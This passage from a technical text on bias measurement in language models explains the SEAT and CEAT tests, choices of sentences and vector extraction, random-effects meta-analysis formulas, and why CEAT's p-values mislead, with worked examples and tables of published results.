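After choosing the names and attribute words, an analyst needs sentences that contain them. Some researchers write short template sentences meant to add as little meaning as possible. Others, including Guo and Caliskan, sample sentences that people wrote for their own purposes. The choice of sentences and the choice of which of the model's numbers to use as a word's vector can both change the size of the measured effect and even its sign.

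### Template sentences and SEAT

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT from words to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into several short templates and represents each resulting sentence as one vector. The name Adam, for example, appears in eight sentences, including "This is Adam.", "Adam is there." and "The person's name is Adam." The attribute word "love" appears in sentences such as "There is love." SEAT then applies WEAT's formulas to the sentence vectors.

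May and colleagues describe these templates as "semantically bleached". Words such as "this" and "there" have little meaning outside a specific situation, so any difference between the vectors for "This is Katie." and "This is Latisha." should come from the names. With natural sentences, a score might reflect the situations in which people tend to mention a name. Templates are also easy to produce, and the same ones are used for every name.

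One of the SEAT tests concerns an intersectional stereotype, the "angry black woman". It compares 15 names of white women with 15 names of Black women. The attributes are 18 words such as "loud", "hostile" and "domineering", and 18 words with roughly opposite meanings, such as "quiet" and "submissive". When May and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors, the effect size d was 0.62 in the stereotypical direction. For BERT it was −0.17 and not significant.

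May and colleagues warn against concluding from a null result that BERT had not learned the stereotype, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none. BERT learned from ordinary text, and nothing in its training was designed to remove stereotypes, so the test may have missed them with these particular names, traits and templates.

Their other results show how much the effect size depends on the sentence. One test measures whether a model links men's names with competence and women's with incompetence. For the same names and traits, BERT's effect size was −0.81 in isolation, 0.39 in the neutral templates, and 1.17 when the names appeared in sentences such as "Donna is an engineer." and the traits in sentences such as "The engineer is productive." None of the three was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

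Some of the p-values were also hard to believe. A test of how mathematics and arts are associated with gender should give much the same result as one that uses science and arts. But the two p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may be less neutral than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

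They found similar oddities in ELMo, a 2018 language model based on recurrent networks, but these may have a simpler cause. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) reported that the SEAT code passed ELMo each sentence as a single string instead of a list of words, so it retrieved vectors for individual characters. Correcting the error raised the effect size for male and female names with career and family words from −0.38 to 1.38. The error did not affect BERT or GPT.

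The sentence tests tended to give more significant results than the word tests, but smaller effect sizes. This may be partly because SEAT's permutation test treats each sentence as a separate item. Eight templates turn 16 names into 128 sentences, so the p-value can fall even though the test has no more names. The templates also differ from one another, which increases the spread of the scores and reduces the effect size d.

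### Natural sentences and their cost

Guo and Caliskan object that a few templates cover very few of the contexts in which a word occurs. In their example, BERT completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but it filled in "wit" for both sexes in a sentence about what a man or woman is known for. An analyst who used only the "known for" sentence would find no gender difference. Guo and Caliskan regard the result from any fixed set of templates as one value from the distribution that CEAT samples. Their sentences come from a collection of 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.

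Husse and Spitz ran CEAT with both kinds of sentence. The table shows the combined effect sizes for tests I1 and I2, which compare African American women's names with European American men's names. A positive value means the names are associated with the stereotypes about their own group. Husse and Spitz used the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, which are language models from 2022.

| Model | I1, templates | I1, Reddit | I2, templates | I2, Reddit |
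|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| BERT | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | −0.53 | 0.48 | −0.84 | 0.30 |
| OPT | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| BLOOM | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

With natural sentences, BERT's effect falls by more than half and GPT-2's changes from negative to positive. Neither column gives the model's "true" bias, because the two measure its associations in different contexts. The template sentences offer little information besides the name, whereas in the Reddit sentences the surrounding words also shape the vector.

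According to Husse and Spitz, those users are mostly young, male and American, so they are not typical of everyone who writes English. They also write about particular topics. Lionel is on the list of African American men's names, but 2014 was a World Cup year, and many comments with that name were probably about the Argentine footballer Lionel Messi. If Reddit users tend to mention one group's names in hostile discussions, those names' vectors may move towards unpleasant words even in a model that would treat the groups alike in identical sentences.

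A CEAT score therefore reflects both the model's associations and the habits of the people who wrote the corpus. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit reflects its contributors' biases, and that they have no reference data to check how well it represents ordinary contexts. Husse and Spitz recommend sampling from other sources, such as news reports and parliamentary proceedings, and from text that the models did not see in training. Researchers can also put both groups' names into the same sampled sentences. If the effect disappears, it probably came from differences between the sentences originally sampled for each group.

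Husse and Spitz report that Guo and Caliskan also shortened the "natural sentences," keeping only four words on either side of the word of interest. A longer comment about Donna's promotion might therefore lose its mention of the promotion.

### The CEAT procedure

CEAT has six steps:

1. Search the corpus for every target word and attribute word, and save the sentences that contain it.
2. Run these sentences through the language model and store the vector for the word in each one.
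3. Draw a context sample by picking one stored vector at random for every word.
4. Compute the association scores and the effect size d from these vectors with WEAT's formulas.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 values of d.
6. Summarise the 10,000 values with a weighted mean, the combined effect size.

Test I1 has 24 names and 26 attribute words, so each context sample contains 50 vectors and requires 624 cosine similarities.

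All 24 names in a context sample are compared with the same 26 attribute vectors, so one unusual sentence for "rich" affects every score. The spread of d reflects the sentences around the attribute words as well as those around the names, and the distribution alone doesn't show how much each contributes. An analyst could find out by keeping the attribute vectors constant and redrawing only the sentences for the names, then doing the reverse.

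Repeated sampling makes CEAT slower than SEAT. On a single processor, Husse and Spitz needed about 450 seconds to run the flowers and insects test on BERT with CEAT, compared with about five seconds with SEAT, excluding the time to produce the vectors. Fewer than 10,000 samples may be enough for most purposes. When Guo and Caliskan repeated their tests with 1,000 samples, the combined effect sizes changed by less than 0.1.

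Step 2 also requires access to the model's internal vectors. Guo and Caliskan could not test GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface did not supply them. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) classes CEAT, like WEAT and SEAT, as a measure of intrinsic bias, meaning bias in a model's internal representations rather than in its performance on a task.

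### Random or fixed sentences, with or without replacement

Guo and Caliskan ran each test in two versions. They randomly selected sentences separately for each model in the random version, and used the same sentences for ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 in the fixed version. The random version is suitable for describing one model across the corpus, but the fixed version is better for comparing models because no model can receive more unusual sentences than the others by chance.

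If both versions sample the same kind of sentence, their results should be almost identical. Since d lies between −2 and 2, its standard deviation cannot exceed 2, so the standard error of the mean of 10,000 independent values is at most 2/√10,000, or 0.02. Yet for BERT, the combined effect size for male and female names with career and family words was 0.92 in the random version and 0.41 in the fixed version. In test I2, the fixed version gave the larger effect size, 1.00 compared with 0.67 in the random version.

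Guo and Caliskan describe the variation between the two versions as low, but chance variation in sampling is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.51, at least with names as common as John and Lisa. The random version was stable, giving 0.91 for the same test with only 1,000 samples. The two collections of sentences probably differed systematically, for example in length or comment filtering. Two CEAT studies can therefore be compared safely only if their sentences were prepared in the same way.

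CEAT samples sentences without replacement for words that occur in at least 10,000 sentences, and with replacement for rarer words. If a name occurred in only 200 sentences, each would be drawn about 50 times on average. The histogram would still contain 10,000 values of d, but they would be computed from only 200 contexts for that name.

This problem probably affects some groups more than others. Husse and Spitz cite Tanisha as a name that is rare in the Reddit data, while names such as Andrew and Matthew are common. If a few comments dominate the results for several African American women's names, another year of Reddit data could give a noticeably different distribution. Reporting the number of distinct sentences for each word would help reveal such cases. The analyst could also draw a new set of sentences for the rare names and see how much the mean changes.

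### Which vector represents the word

A language model produces a vector for each word at every layer. Guo and Caliskan use the vectors from the top layer of BERT, GPT and GPT-2, but for ELMo they sum the vectors from all layers, as is standard. One of ELMo's layers does not depend on the surrounding sentence, so part of each word's summed vector is the same in every context. This makes ELMo's results hard to compare with the other models' and may help explain why its scores vary less.

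Many words also have several vectors within a layer, because BERT and the GPT models split uncommon words into subwords. For example, "Lakisha" might become "La", "ki" and "sha", each with its own vector. Guo and Caliskan use the last subword because GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so it is the only subword whose vector can contain information about the whole word. They do the same in BERT for consistency.

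The alternatives are to take the first piece, to average all the pieces, or to use a vector for the whole sentence. For BERT, the sentence vector comes from a special marker at the start of the text. Husse and Spitz computed CEAT scores with all four methods on Reddit sentences.

| Test and model | First piece | Last piece | Average of pieces | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female names, career / family, BERT | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
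| I1, BERT | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| I2, BERT | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Male / female names, career / family, GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| I1, GPT-2 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| I2, GPT-2 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The choice between first piece, last piece and average clearly matters for the intersectional tests, although Husse and Spitz conclude that it doesn't seem to matter. In GPT-2, the effect in test I1 is either absent or very large depending on which piece the analyst takes. When Husse and Spitz removed every word that BERT would split, no words remained for I1 and I2. The choice doesn't matter for the career test, whose words are all in BERT's vocabulary and so need no splitting.

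The value of 1.17 for the first piece is especially suspicious. GPT-2 computes that vector before it processes the rest of the name, so the vector cannot represent Latoya or Lakisha as a whole. A more likely explanation is that fragments have similar vectors whatever their meaning. The African American women's names and some of the stereotype words about them, such as "darkskinned" and "bigbutt", are the sort of words that a model splits, while "Andrew", "rich" and "tall" usually remain whole. The test would then give a positive d without any stereotype.

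Husse and Spitz state that CEAT uses the first piece, but Guo and Caliskan say they used the last. The table supports Guo and Caliskan's description. For I1 and I2 with the fixed sentences, they reported 0.98 and 1.00 for BERT, and −0.19 and −0.14 for GPT-2. Of the three methods based on pieces, using the last piece comes closest to each of these four values.

Husse and Spitz instead attributed the change of sign in GPT-2 to their use of the full stimulus "fried-chicken", which Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken". This may have contributed, but it is one attribute word out of 26. Husse and Spitz's main results also average the pieces, and switching to the last piece is enough to reduce their score for I1 from 0.48 to zero.

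Sentence vectors are a poor choice for this kind of test. With natural sentences, they reduce BERT's score for I1 from 0.54 to 0.06, presumably because a name contributes little to the meaning of a whole comment. Even with templates, which contain little besides the name, SEAT gave −0.53 for I1 in BERT with sentence vectors and 1.49 with the average of the vectors for each word's pieces.

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, compared ten ways of extracting vectors across 24 languages. They ranked them by a quantity they call bias sensitivity:

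ρ = average, over six WEAT tests and the four word sets in each, of the variance of the cosine distances between pairs of words in the set

A method whose distances vary more should respond more to changes in the word lists, such as when a translator adds local words. The most sensitive method was BERT's embedding layer, which lies below the contextual layers and gives each piece of a word the same vector in every sentence. The static embedding fastText came next. The most sensitive contextual method took the mean of all hidden layers and averaged the pieces of each word. The vector of BERT's opening marker usually scored very low.

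This ranking is a reasonable argument against sentence vectors but a weaker one for averaging the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that sensitivity is a heuristic for comparing extraction methods and does not measure bias. Distances between words can vary for reasons unrelated to social groups, including the splitting of rare words. They also left out the tests with African American and European American names because the names had little relevance in most of the languages, so the ranking does not cover the comparisons where the choice of extraction method matters most. Averaging all the layers also mixes in lower layers, which generally depend less on context, and this could hide some of the variation that CEAT is designed to measure.

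Both templates and averaging remain in use with newer models. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) examines how ten models, from BERT to Qwen3.6-27B, adapt words to their context. It uses about 800 words and 128 templates, and averages results over the pieces of a word where necessary. For an intersectional test, it is sensible to report results for the first piece, the last piece and the average side by side, and to repeat the test with words the model does not split, if enough exist.

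### Combining the effect sizes

Guo and Caliskan summarise the 10,000 values of d with a method from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. They treat each context sample as a study. Meta-analysts generally compute a weighted average. More precise studies have larger weights, as the documentation of the statistics package Stata explains.

The weights depend on what the analyst assumes about the studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect and differ only through error. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary, so it divides the observed variance into variance within studies and variance among them (University of Georgia, *Statistical models*, a guide to meta-analysis). CEAT uses a random-effects model because a name's associations should differ from sentence to sentence.

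Let dᵢ be the effect size from context sample i, Vᵢ its error variance and N the number of samples. The first step is to measure how much the values disagree, giving more weight to those with less error:

Wᵢ = 1 / Vᵢ

Q = Σ Wᵢ (dᵢ − m)², where m is the mean of the dᵢ weighted by Wᵢ

If error were the only source of disagreement, Q would be N − 1 on average. Any excess suggests that the effect really varies between samples. The size of that variation, the between-sample variance τ², is easiest to derive when all the error variances equal V. Each dᵢ then has a total variance of V + τ², so the sum of squared deviations from the mean is (N − 1)(V + τ²) on average. Dividing by V gives the expected value of Q:

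expected Q = (N − 1) + τ² (N − 1) / V

Solving for τ² gives the estimate. The general version, for unequal error variances, replaces (N − 1)/V with a constant c:

c = Σ Wᵢ − (Σ Wᵢ²) / (Σ Wᵢ)

τ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or zero if Q is smaller than N − 1

The remaining formulas give the final weights vᵢ, the combined effect size (CES), its standard error (SE) and a two-sided p-value, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

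vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + τ²)

CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

z = CES / SE

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|z|)]

Suppose that three context samples give effect sizes of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, each with an error variance of 0.2. Their mean is 0.20.

| d | Deviation from the mean | Squared deviation | Squared deviation / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 4.05 |

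The last column adds up to Q = 9.1, well above the expected value of 2. Each Wᵢ is 5, so c = 15 − 75/15 = 10, and the between-sample variance is (9.1 − 2)/10 = 0.71. Each final weight is 1/(0.2 + 0.71), or about 1.10. Because the weights are equal, the combined effect size is still 0.20. Its standard error is √(0.91/3) = 0.55, which gives z = 0.36 and p = 0.72.

A fixed-effect model would give the same mean but a standard error of only √(0.2/3) = 0.26, because it leaves out the variation between samples. The random-effects model includes that variation, so its larger standard error reflects how imprecisely three such different values estimate the average over all contexts.

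The two variances in this example, 0.2 and 0.71, add up to 0.91, the ordinary sample variance of the three values of d. This holds whenever the error variances are equal and τ² is above zero, so in those cases the standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √N. A reader can therefore estimate the spread of a CEAT distribution even if a paper prints only the mean and p-value. For test I1 on GPT-2 with 1,000 samples, Guo and Caliskan report a combined effect size of 0.05 and p = 0.06. Allowing for rounding, the standard deviation of d must be between about 0.8 and 1.0, many times larger than the mean.

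By the same relation, the standard error shrinks as the analyst draws more samples, which is the underlying cause of the problem with CEAT's p-values.

### An unusual definition of error variance

The formulas require an error variance for each d, which Guo and Caliskan define unusually. Their Vᵢ is the variance of the association scores, which is the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d. This variance measures how much the names' scores differ from one another, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain d is.

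Halving every association score changes neither the effect size d nor its precision, but it cuts Guo and Caliskan's Vᵢ to a quarter of its value.

The usual approximation for the sampling variance of a standardised difference between two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ is:

V = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

With 12 names in each group and d = 1.2, this gives about 0.2, the value in the example. If the association scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, Guo and Caliskan's definition would give 0.0025, one-eightieth of that. Using 0.0025 in the example raises Q from 9.1 to 728 and the between-sample variance from 0.71 to 0.9075. The combined effect size and the standard error stay at 0.20 and 0.55 because the two variances still add up to 0.91.

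In a real test, Vᵢ varies across context samples, but this has little effect on the final weights as long as Vᵢ is much smaller than τ². If τ² is 0.2 and the error variances range from 0.001 to 0.01, the largest weight exceeds the smallest by only about 4 percent. The combined effect size is then close to a plain average of the 10,000 values. Q is more sensitive to this variation because its weights, 1/Vᵢ, differ by a factor of ten in this example. The estimate of between-sample variance therefore depends most on the samples in which the names' scores are close together.

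The usual formula would not be a good replacement. It treats the names as a random sample and estimates how much d would change with other names. In CEAT, all 10,000 samples contain the same names and attribute words, so all the variation in d comes from the sentences. Subtracting an allowance for the choice of names would therefore understate the effect of context. Guo and Caliskan's error variance is so small that subtracting it changes almost nothing, which gives a more accurate result.

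The printed definition may also differ from what the released code computes, which matters to anyone who plans to report the between-sample variance. Reproducing the published combined effect sizes would not show which definition the code uses, since both give nearly the same mean. The plain mean and standard deviation of the sampled values of d don't depend on either definition and are easier to interpret.

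## Reading the distribution: what the mean and the p-value leave out

A CEAT run produces 10,000 values of d, which published tables usually reduce to a combined effect size and a p-value. The combined effect size gives the centre of the distribution but doesn't show whether the context samples agree. The p-value adds little, because it depends heavily on how many samples the analyst draws.

### CEAT's results for four models

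Guo and Caliskan tested ELMo, BERT and GPT, all from 2018, and GPT-2, from 2019. These models are tiny by current standards, so their results are now mainly useful for understanding the method. In each cell below, the first number comes from the version with random sentences and the second from the version with fixed sentences. A positive number means an association in the expected or stereotypical direction.

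| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| European / African American names, pleasantness, version 1 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| The same, version 2 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.23 / −0.13 |
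| The same, version 3 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.21 / −0.01 |
| Male / female names, career and family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Mathematics / arts, gender | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| Science / arts, gender | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |
| Mental / physical disease, temporary and permanent | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.08 / −0.23 | 0.10 / −0.21 |
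| Young / old people's names, pleasantness | 0.11 / 0.24 | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.14 |
| I1: African American women, all traits | 1.24 / 1.25 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.02 / −0.19 |
| I2: African American women, emergent traits | 1.25 / 1.27 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.09 / 0.23 | 0.02 / −0.14 |
| I3: Mexican American women, all traits | 1.31 / 1.29 | 0.68 / 0.51 | −0.06 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.32 |
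| I4: Mexican American women, emergent traits | 1.51 / 1.43 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.20 | −0.32 / −0.25 |

With random sentences, the 14 combined effect sizes average 0.88 for ELMo, 0.54 for BERT, 0.22 for GPT and −0.04 for GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four and GPT-2 the least. The first two rows make that conclusion doubtful, because GPT-2 barely separates flowers from insects and places musical instruments closer to unpleasant words than it places weapons. It seems more likely that the test detects little of anything in GPT-2, possibly because of the geometry of its vectors, than that the model lacks these associations.

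The largest gap between two models is in test I4, where the combined effect size is 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan print histograms for this pair, in which each bar shows the share of the 10,000 context samples that fall within a narrow range of d. The bar's colour shows the average permutation p-value of those samples. ELMo's samples are concentrated in a few bars on the positive side, while GPT-2's spread across many bars on both sides of zero. The vertical axis runs to 0.36 for ELMo and 0.12 for GPT-2.

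Guo and Caliskan report that the effect size d typically varies most across context samples in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo, while the average effect is largest in ELMo and smallest in GPT-2. The combined effect size is therefore least informative about individual samples in GPT-2, the model that appears least biased.

### A mean near zero can hide large effects

A combined effect size can be near zero because hardly any context sample shows an association, or because many samples show strong associations in opposite directions that cancel out.

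In GPT-2's result on test I1, strong effects in opposite directions cancel out. The mean over 1,000 samples is 0.05 (p = 0.06), which is conventionally labeled negligible, but the standard deviation implied by these figures is between about 0.8 and 1.0. If the values of d are roughly normally distributed, about 48 percent of the context samples fall below zero, meaning they associate African American women's names with the traits on the European American men's list. Under the same assumption, between 53 and 62 percent of the samples show at least a medium effect by the conventional labels (larger than 0.5 in either direction), and between 32 and 42 percent show a large one (larger than 0.8).

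The calculation makes two assumptions. Recovering the standard deviation requires the 1,000 samples to have nearly equal weights, which is reasonable because the error variances are so small. Converting it into shares requires a roughly normal distribution, and the fit can't be exact because d must lie between −2 and 2. A distribution with a tall peak and long tails would have fewer samples beyond 0.5 than a normal one. But given the limits on d and a standard deviation of at least 0.8, at least a tenth of the samples must lie beyond 0.5, whatever the shape.

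One of the supplementary tests in the same paper, which compares how European American men's and women's names associate with science and arts, partly checks the ranking by spread. Its printed means and p-values imply a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3 for BERT, 0.4 to 0.5 for GPT, and 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-2. This order matches the published ranking for these three models.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of studies. One contains eight real trials of human albumin for critically ill patients, whose results agree closely. The other contains 80 artificial studies with widely scattered results, some favouring the treatment and others not. Higgins and colleagues constructed the second set so that a random-effects analysis gives exactly the same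 mean and standard error for both. A doctor who saw only these two numbers could not tell a consistent treatment from an erratic one. They call reporting only the mean "highly misleading" and argue that the between-study variance matters just as much as the mean.

### Changing the sentences can reverse the sign

The spread within one CEAT run shows how d varies when the analyst draws different sentences from the same collection. The difference between the random and fixed versions shows what happens when the collection itself changes. Of the 56 pairs of results in the table, eight change sign. In these four pairs, both results have p below 10⁻³⁰:

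| Model and test | Random sentences | Fixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, African American women's emergent traits (I2) | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| BERT, science / arts and gender | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, European / African American names and pleasantness, version 1 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, mental / physical disease | 0.10 | −0.21 |

Taken at face value, the first row contains two practically certain findings that contradict each other. One is that GPT associates African American women's names with the stereotypes about African American women, and the other is that it associates them with the traits of European American men. Both findings come from the same model, names and traits.

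Each p-value may be correct as a test of whether the mean over one particular collection of sentences is exactly zero, but neither accounts for the possibility that another collection would have a different mean. The standard error of each result is at most 0.02, so sampling error cannot explain a difference of 0.32. None of ELMo's results change sign. Eight results from the other models do, and none of these is larger than 0.23 in magnitude in either version. A sensible rule for these models would be to ignore the sign of any combined effect size smaller than about 0.25 in magnitude unless it holds in a second collection of sentences.

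Even a stable negative value is hard to interpret. Guo and Caliskan suggest that some of the words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. Husse and Spitz think it is unclear whether a negative score reflects such contexts or a reversed association in the model itself, and they list the interpretation of negative scores as an open problem.

### Why the p-value says so little

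In CEAT, the analyst can produce another thousand context samples by running the program for longer. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the names and attribute words stay the same. A larger sample in an ordinary experiment, by contrast, adds participants and so gives more information about the population.

The three values 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7 from the worked example of the random-effects formulas have a mean of 0.20, with z = 0.36 and p = 0.72. If an analyst copies each value a thousand times and enters the 3,000 values as separate context samples, the mean stays at 0.20, but the standard error falls from 0.55 to 0.014 and z rises to about 14. The p-value drops below 10⁻⁴⁰, even though the copies add no information.

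Real context samples are not copies, but they do overlap. Every one of them contains the same names and attribute words, and for a rare name they also reuse the same few sentences. The effect of the sample size is visible in the published results for GPT-2. On test I1, the combined effect size was 0.05 with 1,000 samples and 0.02 with 10,000, yet p fell from 0.06 to below 0.01. On test I2, the effect went from 0.03 to 0.02 while p fell from 0.26 to below 0.01. In both tests the estimate moved closer to zero and became "significant". (The paper's text names I3 and I4 as the intersectional tests that lost significance with 1,000 samples, but the printed values show that they were I1 and I2.)

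With a standard deviation of 0.9, a mean of 0.02 becomes significant at the 5 percent level after about 7,800 samples, and a mean of 0.001 after about 3.1 million. Guo and Caliskan advise adding samples in steps of 500 when a result is close to a significance threshold. The extra samples make the mean more precise, but any mean that is not exactly zero will eventually become significant, so following this advice tends to produce significant results.

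In their replication, Husse and Spitz ran eight tests on five models, and only two of the 40 CEAT results were not significant. Both of those effects were 0.00 to two decimal places, and even an effect of 0.02, for BERT on the disease test, was significant. Guo and Caliskan report that 13 of their 16 intersectional results are significant and in the stereotypical direction, but that count includes GPT-2's two effects of 0.02. With 1,000 samples, the count would have been 11.

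The usual random-effects test is also of limited interest because it tests only whether the average effect is zero. Higgins and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from others an analyst might want to test: that no study has any effect, that all the effects have the same direction, and that a new study would show an effect. The test cannot tell a set of studies with no effects from a set with large effects scattered around zero. For a language model, it is usually more useful to know whether the association has a consistent direction and how strong it can become.

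### Other names would give other results

The names are also a sample, and a different set of 12 for each group would change d somewhat. The combined p-value does not account for this variation.

ELMo's result on test I2 is d = 1.25, with 12 names in each group. As a rough estimate, the usual formula for the sampling variance of a standardised difference gives this result a variance of about 0.2, and so a standard error of about 0.45.

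This standard error is probably too high, because the formula assumes that d has no upper limit. CEAT's d cannot exceed 2, and it varies less as it approaches 2. Correcting for this lowers the standard error to about 0.22. Part of that comes from the particular sentences in one context sample, and averaging over many samples removes that part. But even 0.22 is more than ten times the largest possible standard error from 10,000 context samples.

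The limit hardly matters for effects near zero, where the formula gives a standard error of about 0.41. GPT-2's results on the four intersectional tests range from −0.32 to 0.38, so any of them could be due to which names happened to be on the list. The same is true of GPT's results. ELMo's effects of 1.24 to 1.51 are much too large to explain this way, and BERT's lie in between.

A permutation test on the names would give a less misleading p-value. The analyst would average each name's association score over all its contexts, then apply WEAT's permutation test to the 24 averages. There are 2,704,156 ways to split 24 names into two groups of 12, so the smallest possible p is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ if the count includes the observed split. "p < 10⁻³⁰" therefore suggests more certainty than 24 names can provide.

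The attribute words raise the same problem. The permutation test reshuffles only the names, so it shows whether the two groups differ on these particular traits, but not whether they would differ on another reasonable list.

### Going back to the individual similarities

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak trace much of the problem to averaging too early. They object that treating each name's averaged score as a single observation discards how many words were averaged and how much their values varied. An average over four words is treated the same as an average over 20, although the second is more reliable. Averages also vary less than the values behind them, so dividing by the standard deviation of the averages can make a small difference look large. They note that CEAT examines a distribution of effect sizes but still standardises differences between averages and ends with one number.

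To support the objection, they simulated data without any bias. Each of the two groups and each attribute set had eight words, and they drew every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. One simulated data set had an effect size of 1.27, though its individual distances showed no obvious pattern apart from a few outliers. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and report that about 38 percent of the runs gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27.

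The 38 percent figure cannot be right for the simulation Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe. If there is no bias, the 16 association scores are independent draws from one distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean of eight scores then has a standard deviation of σ/√8, and the difference between two such means has one of σ × √(2/8), or σ/2. Dividing by σ to get d leaves a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the value of σ used in the simulation, 0.08, doesn't affect the result. An effect of 1.27 is about two and a half standard deviations from zero, and an effect at least that large in either direction should occur in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also call the data set "a rather unusual one", which fits a probability below 1 percent better than one of 38 percent.

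The correction weakens their claim that WEAT's published results could easily arise by chance. The career and family effect of 1.81 in GloVe, for example, would practically never appear in unbiased data with eight names per group. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because about a third of the runs in the same simulation should give an effect larger than 0.5 in either direction, and about 12 percent one larger than 0.8. An analyst who labels effects from short word lists "medium" or "large" without checking whether they could arise by chance will often find bias where none exists.

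Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model of the individual cosine distances. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, the prior, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. "Hierarchical" means that the model estimates values for individual words and for the whole list together. In a gender test it works as follows:

1. Take a word that stands for a group, such as "she", and compute its distance to each attribute word.
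2. Sort the attribute words into four categories: stereotypes associated with the group ("nurse"), stereotypes about a different group ("manager"), ordinary words about people, and neutral words such as "hamburger".
3. Assume that the distances from word w to the attributes in category c vary normally around a mean m(w, c).
4. Assume that the means for all the words in the list vary normally around an overall mean M(c) for that category.
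5. Start with a prior for each M(c) that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and update all the values with the observed distances.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

distance ~ Normal(m(w, c), σ)

m(w, c) ~ Normal(M(c), σ(c))

M(c) ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

Step 4 pools data across the words in a list. If a word has little data, or its data vary widely, the model pulls its estimate towards the list average. The model gives a range of plausible values for each word and each category, so a reader can see whether an association holds across the list or depends on two or three words.

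When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to static embeddings, most of the ranges were wide and most of the differences small. The control categories also changed the interpretation. In an embedding trained on Reddit, gendered words such as "she" were about equally close to stereotypes about their own gender, at a distance of about 0.6, and to stereotypes about the other gender. Comparing the 0.6 only with the distance to neutral words, about 0.9, would have suggested strong bias.

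The model has separate parameters for each group word but not for each attribute word, so an unusual attribute can still distort the overall result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also judge many differences by whether two ranges overlap, which they admit is crude. Two ranges can overlap even when the data clearly support a difference, and the posterior distribution of the difference itself would be a more direct test.

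They worked only with static embeddings. To extend the approach to contextual ones, an analyst could model each cosine similarity as a sum of several parts:

similarity = average + group-by-trait effect + name + attribute word + sentence around the name + sentence around the attribute word + remainder

The group-by-trait effect is the bias of interest. The other terms show how much of the variation comes from each source, so the uncertainty about the bias would reflect the choice of names and traits as well as sentences.

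### What to report alongside the mean

The simplest improvement is to print the histogram with the standard deviation of d and the shares of context samples with d above and below zero. All three can be produced from the 10,000 values the program has already computed.

A prediction interval puts the spread in a form that is easy to compare with the mean. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst has estimated the average effect, while a 95 percent prediction interval shows the range in which a new effect would probably fall. *Random effects meta‐analysis* recommends reporting both when the studies differ. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give the current formula:

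prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

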